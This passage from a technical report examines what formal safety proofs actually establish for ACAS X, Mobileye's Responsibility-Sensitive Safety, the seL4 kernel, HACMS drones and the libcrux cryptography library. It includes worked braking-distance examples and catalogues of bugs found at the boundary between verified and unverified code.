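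The assumption that pilots follow the system's advice can also fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

Cleaveland and colleagues also describe other analyses of ACAS X. In 2017, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues published a verified test of whether a given sequence of manoeuvres could lead to an NMAC. The test allows both aircraft to accelerate, but it requires the whole sequence in advance. Another group searched for encounters in which an NMAC occurs with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the large tables in ACAS Xu, the version for drones, and these networks raise separate questions of proof.

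### The evidence behind approval

Regulators accepted ACAS Xa based on simulations. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, prepared for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, also relied on simulations, which indicated that ACAS Xa would make NMACs less likely, according to its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*.

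The US accident investigator, the NTSB, cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. These figures describe average performance across many encounters and cannot be derived from a theorem about safe regions. Simulations can include turns, sensor errors and slow pilots, but they cover only a finite number of encounters, and their results depend on how well those encounters represent real traffic. A safety case could use simulations to support its claim about overall collision risk, and the safe regions to show that the developers had searched systematically for bad advice.

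The theorem about safe regions also applies to later versions of ACAS X. The grid results apply only to run 13, the version searched, because any change to the table can change the advisory at any point. A developer who wants to cite the 97.7% for a later version would have to repeat the comparison.

Deployment has been slow. Engineers completed the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but in early 2026 the NTSB reported that no operational systems were in use. Europe did not accept the standard until 2025, when a regulation published on EUR-Lex allowed large aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. Airlines are not required to switch. The *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Congress in January, would require the FAA to produce a plan to advance deployment.

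Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress some alerts close to the ground. The grid that Jeannin and colleagues checked has no dimension for height above the ground, so their comparison cannot show where ACAS Xa would withhold an alert because the aircraft is too low. The January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington happened at about 300 ft. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a proposal for the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could keep its alerts active at lower altitudes.

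## A proof about braking distances: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's set of mathematical rules for how an automated car should drive. Mobileye is an Israeli maker of driving technology that Intel bought in 2017. The best-known RSS theorem is about one car following another. Like the ACAS X theorem, it assumes limits on how the other vehicle moves. The car in front may brake suddenly, but no harder than a chosen rate.

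Mobileye wanted a proof because test drives cannot provide enough evidence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour of driving, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. RSS deals with planning, the part of the system that decides how to drive, and its theorem assumes correct sensing and working hardware.

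### Five rules and one formula

RSS turns five rules of ordinary driving into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

The first rule needs a definition of a safe gap. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. For a short response time the rear car does the worst thing possible and accelerates, and then it brakes at a minimum rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide even then. The paper gives the shortest safe gap as:

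$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

- $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars when the front car starts to brake.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
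- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking that the rear car must achieve afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the model allows for the front car.
- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the fourth is the front car's braking distance. The formula therefore compares where the two cars stop.

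The formula improves on older emergency braking systems, which act only when a collision is a second or two away at current speeds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car at 10 m/s that is 3 cm behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap would take 3 seconds to close, so an emergency system set to 2 seconds would not brake. With a response time of 0.5 s and typical values for dry-road braking, RSS requires a gap of about 11 m.

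### The inductive argument

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". Once the response time has passed, it brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The proof that it never hits the front car goes as follows:

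1. The rear car sets off with a safe gap.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the worst case. A proper response therefore leads to a safe gap or a full stop without a collision.
4. The car continues, or sets off again, only with a safe gap, which leads back to step 2.

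The argument covers journeys of any length. It also works in traffic, because the car can apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and follow the strictest limit on its acceleration. This is possible only because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

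Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give similar definitions for sideways movement and prove that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no two cars collide. They then extend the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of this by machine. They proved the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. Their proof depends mainly on showing that the point where the rear car could stop is never beyond the point where the front car could. They also generate runtime monitors that compare the cars' observed motion with the model, since the proof applies only while the two agree.

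### Avoiding collisions and avoiding blame

By the following-distance theorem, a car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The theorem does not guarantee that other cars won't hit it. The RSS paper illustrates this with a picture of a car boxed in on a motorway, which can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, and notes that a car could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

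Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they model their definition of responsibility on the legal duty of care. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for the collision that follows. No cars collide when all of them comply, so every collision involves at least one car that did not. The claim that a compliant car never causes an accident is true in the model partly because of how the model defines responsibility.

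People can still get hurt even though the theorem is true. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red crossing light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits her but is not responsible.

In another example, a pedestrian is standing in a residential street, where she has priority. The calculation assumes that she accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, so she needs only 50 cm of space. A child who runs after a ball without stopping would break this assumption.

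### Braking on a dry road and on ice

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 0.3g, and the front car may brake at 0.9g, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 0.6g, the safe gap is:

$$12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 - 35.4 \approx 37 \text{ m}$$

If ice limits the rear car to 0.1g, only the third term changes:

$$12.5 + 0.4 + 357.2 - 35.4 \approx 335 \text{ m}$$

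The theorem is equally valid in both cases, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the braking value that engineers or software enter. If the software enters 0.6g on a road that allows only 0.1g, the rear car will keep a gap of 37 m and satisfy its own check. If the front car then brakes at 0.9g, the rear car will hit it at about 24 m/s, almost its original speed.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how hard it is to know this value. Brakes fade when they overheat and work less well when wet. Tyres wear, and in a bend they use some of their grip for turning. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

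Slopes matter too. On a downhill slope at angle $\theta$, with a friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyres and road, the best possible braking is:

$$g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the road drops 10 m for every 100 m forwards, the two terms cancel, so the car cannot stop and no gap is long enough.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a designer of RSS, was more optimistic, writing in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power". A car can measure its own response time well, but its braking power depends on road it has not yet reached.

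The front car's braking is even harder to know. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop far faster than its brakes would allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". Engineers can avoid the assumption by treating every car ahead as stationary, which raises the safe gap in the dry-road example from 37 m to 72 m. The researchers think such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to choose reasonable values.

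### Cars that overlap before they stop

Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula itself gives the wrong answer. The formula compares only the positions where the cars would stop. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still braking, even if its calculated stopping position is safely behind the front car's.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The response time is 1 s, the rear car doesn't accelerate, the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives:

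$$\left[\,30 + 0 + \frac{30^2}{2\times 8} - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 4}\,\right]_+ = [\,30 + 56.25 - 112.5\,]_+ = [-26.25]_+ = 0 \text{ m}$$

According to the formula, then, any gap is safe. With a gap of 3 m, this is what the equations of motion give:

| Time | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 3 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 26 m/s | 1 m |
| 2 s | 22 m/s | 22 m/s | −1 m |
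| 7.5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 29.25 m |

A negative gap means the cars would overlap, so in reality they crash after about 1.3 s. The gap shrinks by 2 m during the response time and by another 2 m before the speeds become equal. The cars therefore need a starting gap of at least 4 m.

Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for cases in which the rear car has better brakes and is the faster car at the end of the response time. Combined into one expression, it is:

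$$(v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}A\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r - v_f + A\rho)^2}{2(a_{\text{min,brake}} - a_{\text{max,brake}})}, \quad A = a_{\text{max,accel}} + a_{\text{max,brake}}$$

The safe gap is the larger of this expression and the original $d_{\min}$. In the example, $A$ is 4 m/s² and the expression gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 m.

Whether this counts as an error in RSS depends on which part of the paper one reads. The lemma containing the formula sets no condition on the braking values, but its proof assumes in passing that $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is less than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. That excludes the example, where the values are 8 and 4. The definition of a safe gap is correct, because it rules out a collision at any moment. The inductive argument relies on this definition, so it still works if engineers calculate the gap correctly. Koopman and colleagues describe the case as outside the scope of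 the original analysis and confirm the formula for common situations. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, employed Weast and funded the study, so it helped to find and publish the problem.

The condition is easy to meet if the designers assume that every car ahead has excellent brakes. It can fail when they try to shorten the gap, for instance by estimating that the lorry in front brakes poorly. An engineer who copies the formula from the lemma would get no warning of this. Strauss and Mitsch had to state the condition, $0 < a_{\text{min,brake}} < a_{\text{max,brake}}$, as a premise to verify the theorem in the prover. Their version is the better one to cite in a safety case, along with evidence that the car's software enforces the condition.

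### Proofs for narrow sets of conditions

Few people would accept a car that always keeps the 335 m gap needed for safety in the worst conditions. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, into many small parts called micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry dual carriageway at 54 to 56 mph, and another an icy hill.

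Each part has fixed limits on friction, slope, braking and so on, and engineers prove a safe gap for the worst combination within those limits. While driving, the car estimates which part it is in and uses the gap for that part. It should slow down or stop if conditions fall outside every part.

The proof then has no probabilities in it. All the uncertainty goes into whether the car has chosen the right part. If the other assumptions of the proof hold, then:

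$$P(\text{car hits the one in front}) \leq P(\text{actual conditions lie outside the chosen part})$$

Koopman and colleagues prefer this to putting probability distributions into the RSS formula, because that could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. Their approach also lets the car use imperfect information. When the temperature is near freezing, the car can switch to an "ice" setting before a bridge, because bridges freeze before the rest of the road. If a ball rolls into the street, the car can slow down in case a child follows.

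The switch has to happen early. The car that discovers ice while 37 m behind another at 25 m/s has no guarantee until it has slowed down enough or dropped far enough back. If the front car keeps its speed, a gap of 37 m becomes safe only once the rear car has slowed to about 10 m/s, which takes 15 seconds at 0.1g. A safety case would therefore need evidence about how quickly and reliably the car recognises a change in conditions. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

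### Perception errors

The formula also depends on accurate speeds and distances. If the car in the dry-road example overestimates its gap by 10%, it may keep 33.6 m when it needs 37 m. In the worst case, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect such errors to rarely matter, because a car that drives comfortably will usually keep much more than the minimum safe distance.

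They worry more about missed vehicles and "ghosts", objects that the sensors report but that don't exist. A car that misses the vehicle ahead has no reason to respond, and one that brakes hard for a ghost may be hit from behind. Their solution is to build three sensing systems on different technologies and take a majority vote. Let $p$ be the greatest probability that any one system makes a dangerous mistake of either type. For two systems, let the probability that both make the same type of mistake be at most $c$ times what it would be if they failed independently. Then:

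$$P(\text{dangerous miss or ghost}) \leq 6\,c\,p^2$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000 and $c$ is 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets their target of one in a billion per hour. They conclude that each system needs only about 100,000 hours of test data.

The weak point is $c$, because the limit would be 60 times the target if $c$ were 100. The paper supports a low value by reasoning about the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. This reasoning is plausible but not part of the proof. 100,000 hours of data cannot confirm a low value either, because two independent systems would be expected to fail together only about once in 10 billion hours.

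### "Provably safe"

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their driving policy "provably safe", meaning that it won't cause accidents for which the car is to blame. They add that hardware failures, software bugs or sensing mistakes could still cause such accidents. This is a fair account of the theorem under RSS's definition of blame, although the assumptions about braking appear many pages earlier.

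Other descriptions from the company are less careful. In October 2017, Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* quoted an explanation that the planning module "will never cause an accident", which still limits the claim to planning. The title of an Intel press release went further, offering a "Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles", but a theorem about planning cannot prove that a whole vehicle is safe.

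A later Mobileye leaflet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, draws a conclusion that the theorem does not support. It says that because RSS can be proved correct, testing is "needed only to ensure the implementation matches the specification". But software that implements the formula perfectly can still assume braking of 0.6g on ice, where the car cannot brake that hard. Tests must also cover braking, road conditions and sensors, and the original paper calls for large amounts of test data on sensing.

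The same leaflet lists *Vision Zero* under the subtitle "on a Provable Method for Eliminating Roadway Accidents", but the paper's own subtitle is a question about whether accidents can be eliminated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that if all cars complied with RSS, at least 99% of accidents would disappear. The 99% comes from their estimate that hardware, sensors and software would fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, not from the theorem.

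RSS drew criticism from the start, and some critics thought it was a way to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua called this a misunderstanding, because RSS also requires a car to avoid accidents that would be someone else's fault when it can do so safely. He argued that critics needed to find an accident where RSS assigns blame in a way that conflicts with common sense. His team had found none among 37 types of crash that cover 99.4% of the 6 million cases in a US government study. This is good evidence that the definitions of blame are sensible, but it doesn't show how often a car that follows RSS would crash.

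Shashua also predicted that a properly engineered car would cause a thousand times fewer collisions than human drivers. The 2017 paper assumed that society would want machines to be safer by the same factor. The proof does not establish this reduction, because the collision rate depends on how often the proof's assumptions fail. The press noticed the difference between causing a crash and being in one. In the headline of a sceptical 2018 report, *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California*, The Register joked that the cars would not kill anyone, "At least not on purpose".

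### IEEE 2846 and RSS today

Much of the later work on standards has concerned the assumptions. IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but leaves the numerical values open. Two developers could both follow the standard and choose very different following distances, so a safety case that cites it still has to justify its numbers. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS.

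Mobileye still presents RSS as the foundation of its automated driving. It explains on its website that its cars continually calculate "reasonable worst-case assumptions" and do not consider everything that could happen. This description is more accurate than "provably safe", because it shows that someone has decided what is reasonable. The Chinese company Baidu has included an open-source version of RSS in its Apollo driving platform since 2019.

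Researchers in 2026 use RSS mainly as a measure or a starting point:

- *ScenePilot* (2026) adapts the RSS distances to generate difficult test scenarios, and describes the originals as intentionally conservative.
- *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats RSS thresholds as one way to measure whether a car keeps a safe distance, and building the safety case as a separate task.
- *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any network delay would add to the response time. In the dry-road example, an extra 0.1 s raises the safe gap from 37 m to 41 m.

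*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still overstates the theorem, reporting that under the assumptions of RSS a car's planning decisions "will never lead to a dangerous situation". RSS defines a situation as dangerous whenever the gap to the car in front is too short, and the theorem covers what happens after that. A compliant car can enter a dangerous situation each time the car in front brakes.

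The choice of braking values is still an open problem. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that safety models of this kind usually fix them at design time. It cites studies of real traffic in which values based on average human driving were too risky for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones. It proposes adapting the safety limits to the surroundings with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. This could shorten gaps on dry roads and lengthen them on ice, but it would also make a premise of the proof depend on the AI system's output being correct. If the system mistook ice for a wet road, the car could follow the formula exactly and still be much too close to the car ahead.

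## Verified components inside unverified systems

The RSS theorem is about a driving rule, which a car's software may or may not follow. Some developers go further and prove that code in their product meets its specification. This closes much of the gap between the model and the actual system, but the product also contains code and hardware that the proof doesn't cover. The verification boundary separates the parts covered by a proof from those that engineers trust without one.

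"Trust" has a technical meaning here. Engineers trust a part if an error in it could make the proved property false, whether or not they have good reason to be confident in it. For a proof about source code, the trusted parts usually include:

- the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions and may do so wrongly
- the hardware, which has to carry out those instructions correctly
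- start-up code, which has to put the system into the state where the proof begins
- hand-written interfaces, which may pass wrong data to the verified code or ignore its answers

A developer who calls the whole product "verified" is claiming something about these parts too.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that has full control of a computer's hardware. It is also a microkernel, so it does only a few basic jobs, such as sharing out memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to separate programs. Each of these can reach only the memory and devices for which it holds access rights. Engineers can therefore run a drone's camera software and its flight controls on the same computer and keep the two apart.

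The seL4 project lists four kinds of machine-checked result:

- Functional correctness: the kernel's C code behaves exactly as the specification describes, and does nothing else.
- Binary correctness: the machine code does what the C code does.
- Security: no program can change data without permission (integrity), block other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn information it has no right to (confidentiality).
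- System initialisation: a start-up program gives each component the access rights that the designers wrote down, and no others.

Together, the first three form a chain from the machine code to the security properties. VIPER's designers never completed a chain of this kind. Functional correctness also rules out common classes of programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

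The seL4 developers warn that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so they also test verified code to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
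| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers have found every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
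| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved |
| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak |

The list omits the compiler because the binary proof checks the compiler's output. That proof exists only for some processors and compiler settings, so the compiler belongs on the list for other systems.

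The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, and a program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

The DMA assumption matters for drones and robots because they have many attached devices. Suppose a camera writes its pictures straight into memory. An attacker who takes over the camera's driver could tell the camera to overwrite the kernel, and the access rights that seL4 enforces on programs will not stop the camera. The developers therefore require a proof for any driver that controls such a device. Many computers have hardware that can confine a device to its own area of memory, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes this hardware into account.

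The same page shows that "seL4 is verified" means different things on different computers. On an Arm board called the Sabre Lite, the proofs cover functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, the machine code and system initialisation. On 64-bit Intel processors, they cover only functional correctness and leave out the "fast path", an optimised route through the kernel.

What a proof covers also depends on the build settings. Before compilation, the preprocessor adds, removes and replaces C code according to those settings. The prover analyses the result, so each combination of settings gives it a different program to verify. In the talk *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, Klein (2025) put the number of possible kernels at 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. He described ways to cover many of them with one proof, and reported that every Arm platform seL4 runs on now has verification support.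 A safety case still has to identify the exact configuration installed and the proofs that exist for it.

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns seL4's users that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, and that building on a verified configuration does not guarantee that the whole system isolates its components. Andronick adds that "verified" does not mean free of bugs, and that other projects may use the word for much weaker results.

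The second of these mistakes is the easiest to make in a safety case. If a designer gives the camera software permission to write to the memory that holds a drone's encryption keys, seL4 will enforce that permission. An attacker who controls the camera software can then replace the keys, even though every theorem about the kernel still holds.

### seL4 on a quadcopter and a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, a red team (testers acting as attackers) took over all four of the programme's vehicles. According to AFCEA, the team spent only a month on each.

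The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Researchers wrote a formal model of which components could communicate, used tools to build the software from it, and relied on seL4 to keep the components separate. They wrote new components in programming languages that rule out common security errors. The design can include unverified software, as long as that software stays in its own compartment.

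In one test, attackers targeted the helicopter in flight using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation adds that the red team had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its network than real attackers could expect. The exercises also revealed weaknesses for the developers to fix, according to DARPA (2025).

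This was a large improvement over the starting point, as the isolation proofs would suggest. An attacker gained control of some components but could not use them to reach the critical ones. Still, people had hacked parts of the helicopter, so "unhackable" is the wrong word. Isolation also cannot protect against false information that arrives by a permitted route. If someone transmits fake satellite-navigation signals, seL4 will deliver the resulting position to the flight controls, as the design requires.

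Fox News' *DARPA unveils hack proof drone* quotes Kathleen Fisher, the programme's first manager, as saying the software was "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack". The headline extends her claim to all attacks. In her own summary, *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher wrote that formal methods could make systems "significantly more secure than current norms". Air & Space Forces Magazine later called the quadcopter's software "unhackable", after visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference failed to break into it.

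Strong claims came from inside the project as well as from the press. Darren Cofer, an engineer at Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft work, spoke of proofs that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Proofs about separation and programming errors cannot support a claim that broad. Fisher's phrase "large classes of attack" would suit a safety case if the case named the classes.

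### Bugs on both sides of the boundary in libcrux

libcrux is a library of cryptographic functions from the company Cryspen. Projects at Google and the messaging service Signal use its code. The library has no special connection with autonomous systems, but its programs, proofs and build settings are public, so outsiders can see exactly where the proofs stop.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the cryptographic library libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code and four are in verified specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mismatch between versions of the code for different processors, caused decryption failures in Signal.

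Another of the nine shows how unverified code can mishandle a correct result from verified code. AES-GCM encryption adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. libcrux's verified decryption function correctly returned an error when the tag was wrong, but the unverified code around it responded by crashing, so a single malformed message could shut down the program. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) notes that the correct handling was already in the file, but a programmer had disabled it. A separate VulnCheck record, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, also lists this bug, which Cryspen has fixed.

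The clearest error in a specification concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attack by quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to $d$ bits and later expands them again. The correct expansion of a compressed number $x$ is:

$$\text{Decompress}_d(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so adding $2^{d-1}$, half the denominator, rounds the result to the nearest whole number. libcrux's specification instead added 1,664, which is the right number for compression, where the denominator is 3,329. With $d = 1$, zero should expand to 0, but the specification expanded it to 1,664/2 = 832.

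The program used the correct formula, so users were not affected, but no valid proof could have shown that it matched this specification. Trying to check the proof would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, while the project's documentation listed the module as verified. By default, the tool also accepted a false statement in another module that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit.

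The critics also overstated their case in places. Symbolic Software claims in its post that the specification was wrong for every input at five values of $d$, including 11. But at $d = 11$ it was wrong for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and it correctly expanded 0 to 0. Symbolic Software also argues that fully checked proofs would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition, which is impossible because the program and the definition disagree. In at least two of the four cases that Kobeissi counts as vulnerabilities in specifications and proofs, the program was right and an attacker would have gained nothing, so those errors undermine the claim of proof more than they endanger users.

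### Five types of boundary failure

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises. The table pairs each type with a bug from the two libraries that fits the description:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model of them | A substitute for a missing Arm instruction received the wrong inputs and gave wrong results |
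| Code that calls verified functions omits a necessary check | hpke-rs did not reject an all-zero shared secret, which an attacker could force |
| A consistent specification leaves out a rule that users need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one, which some systems forbid |
| Code that joins verified parts makes a mistake in order or in its choice of variables | Key generation altered a random seed before scrambling it, which removed 5 of its 256 bits of randomness |
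| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The expansion formula for ML-KEM added the wrong number |

More proof of the same kind would not have revealed the missing rule about signatures. To find such a gap, a reviewer has to compare the specification with the published standard and with what users need.

The tools that connect a program to its proof also belong on the list of trusted parts. Cryspen's programmers write in Rust, and a tool called hax translates their code into F*, a language for proofs. The proof is about the translated code. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) points out that the translation process has 35 stages, none of which has its own proof. The process also relies on a library that takes 113 basic operations as given.

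One of these operations rotates the bits of a number. The library specifies the type of the result but not how it relates to the input, so a proof could not distinguish a rotation of 16 places from one of 15. Symbolic Software demonstrated such gaps with small programs written for the purpose, rather than by finding attacks on libcrux. It accepts that hax provides real verification for simple code whose loops have fixed bounds.

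### Cryspen's response and Amazon's practice

Cryspen replied to the early reports on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan (2026), the company's chief research scientist, agrees with much of the criticism in principle. He writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that some code in libcrux has no proof yet, and that users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the proof tools. He adds that the compiled program has no formal guarantee against timing leaks, and that the library is still a pre-release version.

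He also gives figures for HACL*, an older library that he helped to develop. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of low-level code from 245,000 lines of verified source and added 1,800 lines of connecting code. In nine years of use, they twice found errors in the specifications. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often, although it made up only about 1% of the total.

Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published the ML-KEM specification errors and the false statement about 12-bit numbers the same day. The two sides also disagree about how Cryspen runs its proofs. Bhargavan states that developers must re-verify all the code before accepting any change, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on checking for the slowest modules. Both can be right only if "verify" includes accepting some modules unchecked,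 which most readers would not take it to mean.

Much of the argument is about how libcrux is advertised. Symbolic Software objects to the claims that it "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance", because they describe the whole library when only some of its modules are verified. Bhargavan says the company that develops libcrux has begun revising its documentation to be more precise.

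Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute, because he runs Symbolic Software, which does cryptographic audits and released a rival to hpke-rs in May 2026. This is a good reason to be cautious about his judgements of Cryspen's motives, but it matters less for the bugs, which anyone can check in the public code. Some also appear in independent records, such as GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), which describes the faulty Arm substitute as unverified code that led to wrong keys and invalid signatures.

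Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but found that Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon claims proofs only for parts of its library, checks them automatically after every code change, and records what it has verified for which processors. Kobeissi also describes how to audit other projects for such failures.

*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that some of Amazon's proofs cover only fixed input sizes, which the researchers chose to exercise every branch of the code. These proofs cover every possible message of the chosen sizes. A safety case would need a further argument that nothing new can go wrong at other sizes.

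### How verified code has performed

Good evidence shows that verified code has far fewer bugs of the kinds its proofs address. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and its assumptions about hardware. It found others in configurations without proofs, such as those for multicore computers.

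A functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and its specification, so the record of such defects does not show how often users were surprised by the specified behavior. The record covers only the verified code, so it is not evidence that the proof's assumptions hold. It does suggest that the proof tools have not accepted faulty code, which no theorem about the kernel could prove.

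CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, an independent study from 2011, tested CompCert and other compilers for wrong translations, using random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stages, which analyse and improve the program. The study found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time. The errors it did find in CompCert were in the front end, which had no proof.

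A 2017 study found a similar division in verified distributed systems, which run on several computers cooperating over a network. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three of these systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified and unverified parts met. The researchers then built a tool to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

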